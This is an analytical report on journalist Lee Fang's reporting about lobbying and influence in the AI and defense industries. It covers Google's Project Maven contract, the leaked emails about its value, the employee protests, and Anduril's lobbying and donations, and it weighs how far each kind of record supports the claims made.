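# Lee Fang's reporting on AI industry lobbying and influence

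## Lee Fang's career and methods

Lee Fang is an American investigative journalist who reports on lobbying, campaign money and how companies and wealthy donors influence public policy. He wrote for the political site ThinkProgress, then for the magazine The Nation and the news site The Intercept. Since 2023 he has published mainly on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. His work on artificial intelligence includes a 2018 account of internal Google emails about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applies AI to military imagery. He later wrote about lobbying by the weapons company Anduril and the fight over AI regulation.

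### From ThinkProgress to Substack

Fang came to journalism through Democratic politics. As a student, he led the University of Maryland College Democrats and interned for two Democratic members of Congress, according to *Lee Fang*, Razib Khan's summary of a podcast interview. From 2009 to 2011 he was an investigative blogger at ThinkProgress, a project of the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress Action Fund. According to his staff biography at The Intercept, he was the first to detail how the billionaire Koch brothers financed the Tea Party movement. In 2012 he co-founded Republic Report, a blog about political corruption, and became a fellow of the Nation Institute's Investigative Fund. He published *The Machine: A Field Guide to the Resurgent Right* in 2013.

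Fang joined The Intercept on 17 February 2015. Betsy Reed, who had edited his articles at The Nation, announced that he would continue to cover political corruption, with special attention to military and intelligence contracting. His 2018 Google story was part of his coverage of that contracting. That year he shared the Park Center for Independent Media's Izzy Award for independent journalism with his colleague Sharon Lerner, the reporter Dahr Jamail and the author Todd Miller.

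Fang left The Intercept for Substack in the spring of 2023, but he also publishes elsewhere. UnHerd, a British opinion site, lists him as a contributing editor. His author page at RealClearInvestigations, an American investigative reporting site, has nine entries from between January and October 2025, two of them with the same summary. Their subjects range from the Los Angeles fires to an online campaign, linked to Israel, to recruit Iranians against their government. One entry, dated 13 August 2025, is about AI lobbying, and its summary is identical to the subtitle of an article on Fang's Substack. Another has a joint byline for RealClearInvestigations and LeeFang.com, the Substack's address, so the two outlets share at least some of this work.

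### What each kind of evidence can prove

Most of Fang's stories start from publicly available records. He told Darren Ankrom in *The Backstory* (2013) that he tries every approach he can think of, but that it helps most to know what is already online: nonprofit tax forms, agency records, and the proposals and brochures that lobbyists and public relations firms upload to document-sharing sites. Few reporters read these, he said, because they are so disorganized. He also analyzes stories in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* to work out which documents they relied on. In a later talk, Sentient Media's *How to Build an Investigative Story with Lee Fang of The Intercept*, he recommended comparing a company's presentations to investors with its public statements, and finding several witnesses to back up a whistleblower.

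The most important record in Fang's AI reporting is the lobbying disclosure, a public filing in which US lobbyists report their clients, fees and the issues they raised. Federal laws of 1995 and 2007 require it, according to The Journalist's Resource, a guide for reporters, and lobbyists must update it four times a year. The entries can be very vague. In one filing in ProPublica's database, the lobbyists described their subject as issues related to "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". Such an entry shows who paid whom to lobby on AI, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether any official agreed.

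The filings also miss people who lobby without registering. In a feature for The Nation on what he called shadow lobbying, Fang argued that the influence industry was growing even as registered lobbying declined. As The Nation's *Lee Fang: The Rise of Shadow Lobbying* recounts, he partly blamed an executive order by President Obama that barred registered lobbyists, which gave people in the trade a reason not to register. Totals drawn from the disclosures can also overstate AI lobbying. For *Generative Influence*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen counted lobbying as AI-related if a disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers even once. A hospital company with one line about AI in a long list therefore counts alongside a company that sells only AI.

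Fang often combines these filings with the career histories of the people in them to trace the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts fund or regulate. For example, in his August 2025 article, *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*, Fang found more than 500 entities lobbying on AI policy and named former members of Congress who now work for some of them. Former senator Richard Burr had registered as a lobbyist for Lazarus AI, which sells to the Defense Department, and former representative Cheri Bustos had registered as one for OpenAI. Others in the article hold looser positions. Former senator Laphonza Butler is a consultant to OpenAI, and former senator Kyrsten Sinema advises a law and lobbying firm and said in its promotional video that she looked forward to working with AI companies.

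All of that is solid evidence of hiring. Fang then concluded that AI firms "are taking control of the policymaking apparatus" to write the rules for themselves. To support that conclusion, he needed to identify a bill or regulation that one of these people changed, and the article has none. It also has no reply from the companies. Reporters across the field can usually document a payment and a favorable decision, but rarely that one caused the other. In a tip sheet from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), a reporter named Grimaldi remarked that the "quid" and the "quo" of a quid pro quo are easy to find and the "pro" is hard.

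Campaign finance filings have a similar limit, and how much they reveal depends on the type of organization. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors, so reporters can trace the money of groups such as Leading the Future. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the group claimed $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on politics without having to name its donors publicly, often organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. If such a group gives to a super PAC, the filing names the group but not its donors. The Center for Public Integrity found that large US companies had given at least $173 million to politically active nonprofits in roughly one year.

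A government contract is proof that an agency agreed to buy something from a particular company, usually at a stated price. It seldom includes the reasons that company won or a record of what the agency did with the product.

Leaked emails reveal more about motive because people wrote them without expecting outsiders to read them, but they still prove only what the writer wrote. The Center for American Progress Action Fund published an early example, which included Fang's reporting, about a security contractor named Barr. To show how his firm could intimidate people, Barr had emailed a lawyer at Hunton & Williams personal details about a colleague there who represented the US Chamber of Commerce. The message is good evidence of what Barr was offering, but not of whether the Chamber wanted it. The Chamber dismissed the emails as a "baseless attack".

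Fang also goes to conferences and trade shows and questions people there. He told Ankrom that bodyguards at a meeting of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, put him in a headlock and threw him out. An executive's remarks at such an event are first-hand evidence of how the company presents itself to customers and officials. But people at trade shows are there to sell, so a boast about a product or a friendly senator needs a second source.

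### Fang's view of influence, his politics and his funding

Fang traces his interest in the subject to the free lunches at Washington think tanks. He grew up near the city and did a series of internships there, and he noticed that on almost any day he could eat well at a think tank, nearly always a conservative one. He told Ankrom that the movement behind the lunches had "the money to buy politicians, to buy discredited ideas" and spread them among the public. In the same interview, he said he includes many examples in his articles because he thinks the quantity of evidence persuades, and because he wants other reporters to have enough material to follow up the story themselves.

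In his talk for Sentient Media, Fang said more broadly that ordinary people go unheard and that "the system is rigged in many respects". The conclusion of his AI lobbying article applies that view to a new industry. Some people in the article also appear in his earlier work. It identifies Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, as a past lobbyist for OpenAI. In 2014, Fang wrote about Coleman's work for the Saudi government in an article that Type Investigations lists among Fang's bylines.

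Other writers mostly place Fang on the left, with reservations. In 2020 the liberal columnist Jonathan Chait called him left-wing, well to the left of the Democratic Party on economics but near its middle on race and gender. Khan writes that Fang "clearly comes out of the Left" but now has no clear partisan side, and that some of his findings, such as Pfizer's funding of groups that pushed for vaccine mandates, please the right more. In a welcome that appears in The Informer Post's *Welcoming Lee Fang to Substack*, the journalist Matt Taibbi praised Fang's "tendency to hit in both directions". According to Khan, Fang exposed that Pierre Omidyar, whose money launched The Intercept, supported defunding the police while personally investing in private security companies.

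Fang calls his Substack nonpartisan. In a fundraising letter to readers, he wrote that it relies on subscriptions "for total editorial independence" and that he hires editors and others for particular projects, but he gave no figures.

### The Chamber of Commerce dispute

One of Fang's early stories shows how far a documented money trail can support an accusation. On 5 October 2010, ThinkProgress published his article on where the US Chamber of Commerce got some of its money. The article remains available on Truthout as *Foreign-Funded “US” Chamber of Commerce Running Partisan Attack Ads*. The Chamber is a business lobby and a 501(c)(6) organization, the tax category for trade associations, and like a dark money group, it does not have to name its donors. Before the 2010 midterm elections, it promised to spend $75 million, mostly against Democrats.

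Fang drew his evidence from the Chamber's own documents. The Chamber ran "business councils" for trade with particular countries, which foreign companies could join. The Bahrain council's membership form included instructions to send payment directly to the US Chamber. Fang estimated that foreign businesses paid more than $100,000 a year through this council and more than $200,000 through the Indian one. He reported that the dues went into the general account that also paid for the attack ads. Anticipating the reply that the Chamber had internal controls, he argued that "foreign money is fungible", meaning that foreign money spent on an office frees American money for ads. Citing unnamed legal experts, he wrote that the Chamber was "likely skirting" the ban on foreign money in US elections.

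US law forbids foreign companies from spending on elections, directly or indirectly. But keeping foreign money in the same account as election money is not enough to break the law, as Viveca Novak explained in *The Chamber and Foreign Contributions* (2010) for FactCheck.org. In a 1992 opinion, the Federal Election Commission let the US subsidiary of a Japanese company give to state and local candidates if it could show by "a reasonable accounting method" that it had enough money from other sources to cover the gifts. On the day Fang's article appeared, Senator Al Franken, a Democrat, asked the commission to investigate the Chamber, but he conceded in his letter that commingling was not illegal in itself.

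The Chamber denied the charge. Its statement, *Chamber of Commerce rebuts Obama deceit on Foreign Money and Political Spending* (2010), said that its 115 affiliated chambers abroad paid about $100,000 in total dues and that money from these affiliates and the business councils supported international programs. The Chamber would not describe its accounting. ThinkProgress then raised its count to at least $885,000 from more than 80 foreign companies. When Chamber officials called the councils independent, ThinkProgress' *Chamber’s Latest Lie* pointed out that Chamber employees staffed them and that applicants made out their checks to the Chamber. The post also noted that the Chamber could have put the money in a separate Chamber nonprofit that bought no political ads.

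Joseph Picard's *Chamber pressed on foreign contributions* (2010) quotes Fang's reply, "We've caught them collecting $885,000." Fang added that the list was partial and that the Chamber refused to name the funders of its ads. His reply was a good answer to anyone who doubted that the Chamber took foreign money, but it did not address whether the Chamber had spent that money on ads.

By then Democrats had turned the story into a campaign theme. The activist group MoveOn.org dropped Fang's "likely" and stated that foreign corporations were funding some of the $75 million. Brooks Jackson, in *Foreign Money?* (2010), also for FactCheck.org, found "little basis in fact" for this wider claim, though he described Fang's hedged claim as speculation too. Robert Farley, in *The facts on foreign money in the 2010 campaign*, rated President Obama's more careful version Half True because the concern about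 disclosure might be legitimate, but Democrats had no evidence that foreign money had paid for the ads.

The amounts weaken the legal accusation further. The Chamber's budget was about $200 million, so the documented foreign dues were less than half of one percent of it, which is very little support for the words "foreign-funded" in Fang's headline. If the commission had applied its 1992 test, the Chamber would have needed $75 million from American sources. Even if foreign dues had been a hundred times what ThinkProgress found, more than $110 million of the budget would still have been American. The argument that money is fungible still holds economically, since any extra income makes room for other spending, but that effect was not a violation under the commission's test.

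Fang's claim about secrecy had stronger support. A spokesperson for Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, told Picard that nobody could know for certain what the Chamber did with the foreign money unless it opened its books. The Chamber said it would not open them.

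## Google's Project Maven contract

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work formed a Pentagon team to apply machine learning to drone video. Google joined the program as a subcontractor that September without announcing it. Thousands of Google employees later objected to the work, and the company left when its contract expired in March 2019. Fang covered the contract for The Intercept. His main claim, that Google expected the program to bring in $250 million a year, is based on one sentence in a leaked email.

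### What the software did

The military's drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to automate part of this work. People labeled the vehicles, buildings and other objects in sample images. Engineers trained a model on those labels, and the model then marked similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. The Pentagon wanted the model to recognize up to 38 categories of object, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article by Conger and Cameron that first revealed Google's role.

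Early versions of Maven's software worked badly. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found some value in it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Still, more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

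### The contract through ECS Federal

Google employees had learned of the project from an internal mailing list the week before Gizmodo published its story on 6 March 2018, and some were already outraged. The same day, Fang (2018), in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project*, credited Gizmodo with the news and added that Google had no direct agreement with the Pentagon. It worked through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, an arrangement that Fang described as "obscuring the relationship from the public".

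When the Pentagon hires a main contractor that then hires other companies, the public record of the deal may name only the main contractor. Jack Poulson, who researches military contracts at the group Tech Inquiry, told Marketplace (2020) that the federal procurement records for the Project Maven contract do not mention Google.

ECS was Maven's usual contractor, so the Pentagon probably did not choose it just to disguise Google's involvement, although The Intercept later wrote that Google had "sought to conceal" the contract by working through ECS. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement that the Pentagon awarded for the program between September 2018 and February 2020. Three of the contracts went to ECS. Amazon and Microsoft also worked on Maven as subcontractors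 to ECS.

But emails from Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, are good evidence that Google wanted to control when the public found out about the contract. In September 2017, she told colleagues that the terms with ECS ruled out press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval. The Intercept (2019) quoted another email in which she planned a call to stress "the need to keep Google under the radar". She also expected the secret to come out eventually and asked whether Google should announce the deal on its own terms.

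When an Intercept reporter requested documents on Google's part in Maven under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them, arguing that an adversary could use them to identify weaknesses in military AI. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the department also deleted the public record of a $142 million Maven contract with ECS. The leaked emails are therefore the main evidence of what Google agreed to, and no contract is available to check them against.

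### "Non-offensive uses only"

Google responded to the first reports by saying that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was supplying open-source programming tools to help recognize objects in unclassified data, and that it was working on policies and safeguards for military uses of machine learning.

The software did not fire anything, and a person reviewed what it flagged, but the video was analyzed partly to choose targets. Fang reported in The Intercept that Google's team was helping analysts interpret drone images "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". The Pentagon had already announced that analysts used Maven for drone strikes on the group in the Middle East. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms also supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Google's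 phrase is therefore defensible only as a description of the software alone, and is misleading about the operation as a whole.

There was still a serious case for helping. In *Pentagon’s Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018), Theodore Johnson, a retired Navy commander, said the military did not have enough people to watch every minute of video. Missing a detail can lead to strikes on the wrong people. One member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would have prevented a friendly-fire attack he witnessed in 2011. Another blamed Google's resistance for a US drone strike that killed ten Afghan civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, because he thought the protest had delayed better software.

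The Kabul argument is speculative, because nobody can know whether an uninterrupted Google contract would have produced a system good enough to change the decision there. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the company left, and another firm maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020. A Google engineer who opposed the work complained to Manson that people who say military AI will save lives rarely explain how. Kraus answers that it can spot civilians whom analysts miss, but he notes that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. He considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

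### The leaked emails and the $250 million

By the end of May 2018, the size of the contract had become an issue inside Google. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, had told employees at a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, according to the *New York Times*. On 31 May, Fang published *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), based on a chain of internal emails from the previous September. The *Times* had obtained some of the same emails, and Fortune (2018) discussed the *Times* report on 30 May, the day before Fang's story appeared. Fang's story is important mainly for what it reported about the money involved.

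The figures come from two sentences in Black's summary of the new deal. In the first, she put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with "$15M to Google" over 18 months. In the second, she told colleagues that as Maven expanded they should "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

The first sentence contradicts the figure Greene gave employees. Google's share was $15 million, two thirds more than she had said. Greene may have meant an annual figure, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year, but this is a guess. Google did not explain the difference. Its spokesperson Jane Hynes repeated an earlier statement that the company's planned AI principles would rule out using AI in weapons, and declined to comment further on the emails.

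Fang took the second sentence to mean that Google expected its own revenue to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year. Other outlets, including VentureBeat (2018), repeated this, and The Intercept treated it as settled in later articles. But Black may well have meant the budget of the whole program. "Spend" and "budgeted" describe what a customer plans to pay. In the previous sentence, she separated the total deal from the part that went "to Google", but she did not say that the $250 million would go "to Google".

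The Pentagon's later budgets fit this second reading closely. Congress authorized $93.1 million for Maven in fiscal 2019, up from $16 million the year before, according to Cassano. Defense Daily gives $221 million for fiscal 2020 and a request of $250 million for 2021. The budget book from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (2020) lists the exact request as $250.107 million for all of Project Maven. Black was writing more than two years earlier, so the match could be a coincidence, but the Pentagon plans its spending several years ahead, and she could have seen an early projection.

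The sums that contractors received also make it look unlikely that Google alone would have earned $250 million a year. ECS, Maven's main support contractor, won three contracts worth a little over $364 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. At $250 million a year, Google would have earned more than that in 18 months. After Google left, Microsoft received about $30 million of Maven work and Amazon about $20 million, Data Center Dynamics reported. Both sums came from subcontracts under ECS's deals with the Pentagon, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

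Fang's broader point still holds after the correction. Google was due to receive 50 to 60 percent of the initial deal. If it had kept that share of a $250 million program, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year, many times what Greene told employees. Black also wrote that Maven was "directly related" to a memo about moving the Defense Department to the cloud. Fang did not have the memo, but he inferred that it concerned JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, which the Pentagon had announced that week. Black added that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, and called this "priceless". Conger and Cameron noted that Amazon and Microsoft could already offer the government cloud services for secret data, while Google could not. The emails are therefore strong evidence that Google's sales team saw Maven as a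 way into a much larger market, though they only weakly support the sum in Fang's story.

WinBuzzer (2018) also wrongly attributed the figures to Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, while Fang's article attributes them to Black. Li's messages in the same chain were about publicity. She called the contract "red meat to the media" and worried about a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She and Greene had been promoting what she called "Humanistic AI", and she urged colleagues to protect that image. In the messages Fang quoted, she did not discuss the price or object to the work itself.

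### The employees' protest

The opposition started inside Google, where the engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The press reports in March then made the dispute public. By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the *New York Times*. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". In May, according to Fortune (2018), Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

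Greene announced on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following March, news that Gizmodo again reported first. The Intercept reported the same day, citing people with knowledge of the decision, that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Google published its AI principles later that month, committing not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew from bidding for JEDI in October, according to a timeline in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

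The announcement came one day after Fang's story about the emails, but earlier events suggest that Google was responding to its employees. By the end of May, they had been protesting for about three months, and Greene had told them in April that Google was drafting ethical principles (Fortune, 2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. The leaked figures probably made Greene's position harder by showing employees that she had understated the contract, but no source has shown that the figures changed the decision.

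In the survey *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 59 percent of the machine learning researchers who responded supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9 percent opposed it. The employees' protest had little effect on the program. Congress approved the Pentagon's full request for Maven in the summer of 2018, and other companies took on the work.

### Crowd workers and the handover

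Two later articles in The Intercept covered parts of the project that the protest had barely touched. The first, on 4 February 2019, was about the people who labeled the training images. Emails that The Intercept obtained show that in October 2017 Google sent raw overhead images and instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which paid large numbers of people online to do small tasks such as drawing boxes around objects. Many of its workers lived in countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and such websites paid as little as $1 an hour.

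Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in an interview at a trade show in September 2018. He said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers stay anonymous. Internal emails support the same account, which makes this some of the firmest evidence in the Maven coverage. The former workers The Intercept quoted described how the platform normally operated, but the article does not establish that any of them had labeled images for Maven. When asked whether the labeling had continued, Google referred questions to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

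Pleskow said he knew of no ethical complaints from the workers after the news about Maven broke. This is hardly surprising, because people who draw boxes for an unnamed customer have no way to know there is anything to object to. Google's engineers could object because they found out what the project was for.

The second article appeared on 1 March 2019, just before the contract ended. The Intercept (2019) had obtained an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker repeated that Google would not renew the contract, but wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use ordinary Google cloud computing "to support some workloads". He said this meant basic computing power and excluded Google's AI services. He also said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor.

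The Intercept concluded that Google "appeared to hedge" on its commitment to cut ties with Project Maven. Google let its contract lapse, which was all it had promised. But an employee who had signed a letter telling the company to stay out of the business of war could reasonably have expected more, and Walker's email disclosed only part of what would continue. According to Kraus's account of Manson's book, the Maven team also kept using the algorithms Google had supplied.

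### Google's return to military AI

In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", after OpenAI and xAI made similar agreements. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) put the number at more than 600 and reported that the signatories feared lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This time Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

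The 2026 letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the one in 2018, and by then rivals of Google had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Some employees had seen early on that relying on protest was a weakness. In August 2018, two of them circulated a letter against a censored search engine Google was planning for China. They warned that staff could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions, and called the effort "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

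The new agreement is also much broader than the old one. In 2018 Google defended its work on Maven by saying it involved unclassified data and no offensive use. The 2026 terms cover classified networks and allow any lawful use.

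## Anduril, Google's investments and the politics of military AI

Other technology companies were joining Project Maven as Google withdrew. One was Anduril Industries, founded in 2017 by Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset. Fang revealed Anduril's Maven contract on 9 March 2019 in an article for The Intercept, *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins*. The article also traced the company's lobbying, donations and hires, so it is a useful test of how far such records help explain a government contract.

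### Anduril's work on Maven

Anduril's main product, Lattice, combines data from ground sensors and small helicopter drones into a three-dimensional model of an area. The company was connecting Lattice to virtual reality for the Pentagon so that soldiers could view the front lines, identify possible targets and direct unmanned vehicles. According to documents Fang viewed, Anduril had completed the first phase of research, and the initial plan was to use the system in Afghanistan.

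The article does not reproduce the documents or give the contract's value. Anduril and the Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment, so readers have to rely on Fang's description. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2018, Luckey had hinted at secret work, mentioning military bases, the US border and "some other infrastructure I can't talk about". He could have been referring to a Maven contract or to many other projects.

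### Lobbying, donations and hires

Anduril paid the lobbying firm Invariant $290,000 in 2018, according to disclosures Fang cited. Invariant's founder, Heather Podesta, is a Democratic fundraiser. According to the filings, the lobbyists worked on border security spending and on educating lawmakers about AI for "military force protection". ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries* lists the bills named in the company's filings, many of which are annual spending bills for defense and homeland security. Those bills set how much agencies can spend on products like Anduril's but seldom specify which company gets the money.

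Luckey gave his own money to Republicans, including $100,000 to Donald Trump's inauguration through a company he had founded and more than $670,000 to Republican congressional campaign funds over two years. He also supported senior members of the defense and appropriations committees. With a Republican founder and a Democratic lobbyist, Anduril could reach both parties.

But Luckey was a committed partisan before he had anything to sell to the Pentagon. In 2016 he gave $10,000 to a group that paid for a billboard attacking Hillary Clinton. Trump was inaugurated in January 2017, before Anduril existed, although Luckey had already discussed reforming defense contracting with his future business partner, Trae Stephens. Political conviction could explain much of the giving, but a business motive is more plausible for the gifts to lawmakers who oversee military budgets.

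Stephens, a former intelligence official, worked at Founders Fund, billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firm. He handled Defense Department matters on Trump's transition team, then became Anduril's chair. In November 2018 the company announced it had hired Christian Brose, previously a top staffer on the Senate Armed Services Committee, as head of strategy. Fang called this Anduril's first major revolving-door hire.

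Anduril was starting its Maven work by August 2018, about three months before it announced Brose's appointment, so his hiring probably does not explain how it won the contract, though he could have helped with later ones. Stephens served on the transition team early enough to have affected the award, but the article does not name any official he approached or any decision he influenced.

Another hire connects the story to Fang's earlier work. Matthew Steckman, Anduril's head of corporate and government affairs, was an executive at the data company Palantir in 2011, when hacked emails revealed a plan by Palantir and two other contractors to spy on critics of the US Chamber of Commerce. Steckman wrote that he and a colleague were "spearheading this from the Palantir side". Palantir briefly put him on leave. Steckman's past is a reason to look closely at how Anduril deals with its critics, but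 it has no bearing on how the company won its contract.

Another, simpler explanation for Anduril's early success is that the government was looking for companies like it. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security both opened offices in Silicon Valley in 2015, under President Obama. Anduril pitched its border surveillance system through the Homeland Security office, and a ten-week trial reportedly helped agents catch 55 people. Luckey said he probably would not have started the company without the work of Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. These details, all of which Fang included in his article, suggest that demand for Anduril's technology came before most of its lobbying.

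### The donation to Will Hurd

The article comes closest to linking money with policy in the case of Will Hurd, then a Republican congressman from Texas. Luckey gave Hurd $2,700. Hurd helped Anduril find a landowner willing to host a test of its sensors, as Wired had reported. Fang wrote that Hurd "later sponsored legislation to finance a virtual border wall likely using Anduril's technology". Fang did not write that Hurd sponsored the bill in return for the donation, but a reader could easily infer it.

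The word "later" is doubtful. Hurd introduced the bill, the SMART Act, on 27 July 2017, only months after Luckey left Facebook. CNN (2017) reported that Hurd was already using Anduril's estimates to promote it. He said sensors and other technology would cost at most $500,000 a mile, compared with $24.5 million a mile for the wall Trump wanted. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, wrote that Hurd had "teamed up" with Luckey on the idea, so the two men were working together by the summer of 2017. Fang's article does not date the donation. If Luckey made it after July, it looks more like support for an ally than an inducement.

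The sum was also small, less than half of one percent of what Luckey gave to Republican congressional funds, though it was the most an individual could then give a candidate for one election.

Hurd had other reasons to want the bill. His district included more than 800 miles of the border, and he had argued that no single solution would work along all of it. Two days before he introduced the bill, a senior Border Patrol official told a House subcommittee that the agency's surveillance systems could not communicate with one another. Forum Together's *Summary* lists eight original cosponsors from both parties and a plan to clear invasive plants along the Rio Grande. The summary in LegiScan's *US HB3479* (2017) names no company and calls for "the most practical and effective technology available", such as radar, drones and sensors. The bill died in committee, so Anduril gained nothing from it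 directly.

Support for the idea extended beyond Luckey's friends. President Biden's 2021 immigration bill had a section on "smart technology" at the border, according to *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021). By then Anduril had a contract for 200 surveillance towers.

The sequence establishes that a company only months old supplied the cost estimate for a bill that would have created a market for its product, and that a congressman used that estimate in public. This is influence through information, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that the $2,700 donation had any effect. The sequence does not establish that the donation changed a vote. To go further, a reporter would need the date of the gift, correspondence between Anduril and Hurd's office, or a record of Hurd's views before he met Luckey.

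Hurd eventually joined a different defense startup, the radar maker Chaos Industries, as chief strategy officer in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA-Vet-Turned-Congressman Joins Lonsdale-Backed Defense Startup* (2024). A job with another company seven years later is very weak evidence of why he sponsored the bill.

Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a more recent law, would be a better place to look for the effects of lobbying, because it passed and clearly helped Anduril. The Intercept (2025) reported, two years after Fang had left, that the act essentially gave the company a monopoly on new border surveillance towers. The act provided more than $6 billion for various border security technologies. In December 2025 Anduril won a $363 million contract for more than 200 long-range towers, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range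 Surveillance Towers*.

### Luckey's argument for military AI

In August 2018 Luckey and Stephens published a column in the *Washington Post* that criticized Google for abandoning Maven. They wrote that technology companies that want peace should "stand with, not against" the US defense community. In a post on his website, *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, Luckey asked readers, "Which side will you choose?" As Fang pointed out, the column did not mention that Anduril was beginning its own work on Maven. Luckey and Stephens should have disclosed this because they were defending a program that was about to pay their company, though their financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong.

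The strongest version of the argument is that military AI is coming whether or not American engineers build it. China is spending billions on the technology and can train it on surveillance data from its whole population. Russia may build weapons that find and fire on targets without human intervention. A treaty would mainly restrain the countries that keep their promises, which is why Luckey had no hope for a "digital Geneva Convention". He told the Lisbon audience that "technological superiority is a prerequisite for ethical superiority". If an engineer in California refuses military work, autonomous weapons will still exist, and the best ones are more likely to belong to governments that no voter or court can restrain.

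The claim about treaties is hard to dismiss because hidden software is difficult to inspect. The claim about engineers is weaker. Amazon, Microsoft and Anduril all worked on Maven, so the Pentagon still had help despite Google's refusal. Rival countries would have benefited only if the replacements were slower or worse. A refusal by every capable American company would have left the Pentagon without such help, but Google's employees could not have caused that.

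Luckey's case also depends on democracies using the technology with more restraint than their rivals. He said the United States "has a really strong record of protecting human rights", and Fang paraphrased him as saying that it should be trusted to use AI without ethical constraints. If the paraphrase is fair, Luckey weakened his own argument, since enforceable rules are one of the main reasons to trust a democracy with such weapons. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considers the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

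Exports are another difficulty. Anduril said it would sell to US allies but not to Russia or China. It did not answer when asked whether those allies included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy. Some dangers critics raised, such as hackers taking over a weapon or an automated response starting a war by accident, would remain even if democracies had the most advanced systems.

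Luckey also argued that startups would build better weapons than traditional contractors. The Pentagon often pays those contractors their costs plus an agreed profit, which he said discourages breakthroughs. But Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, reported crashing drones, failing undersea vehicles and other testing problems at Anduril. The company defended them as a normal part of innovation by trial and error, and its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, accused established contractors of "fighting dirty".

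### Google's investments through Gradient Ventures

Google kept financial ties to military AI after it left Maven. On 23 July 2019, The Intercept reported that Gradient Ventures, an investment fund inside Google, had backed two startups with military or police customers. Cogniac supplied the US Army with software to analyze images from battlefield drones. It also worked for a sheriff's office in Arizona that wanted to detect people crossing the border. CAPE Productions made software that let police fly drones remotely. The company said the software had contributed to 21 arrests in Chula Vista, California.

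Besides money, the fund promised its companies access to "vast swaths of training data that Google has accumulated", training in AI and visits from senior Google engineers, according to internal emails. Some Google employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, objected that these investments let the company avoid its commitment to vet and disclose military and police uses of its AI.

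Google replied that Gradient took only minority stakes of $1 million to $10 million and did not run the companies. It said the companies received routine access to publicly available data tools, that Cogniac did not have a Google engineer at the time, and that Gradient followed Google's AI principles.

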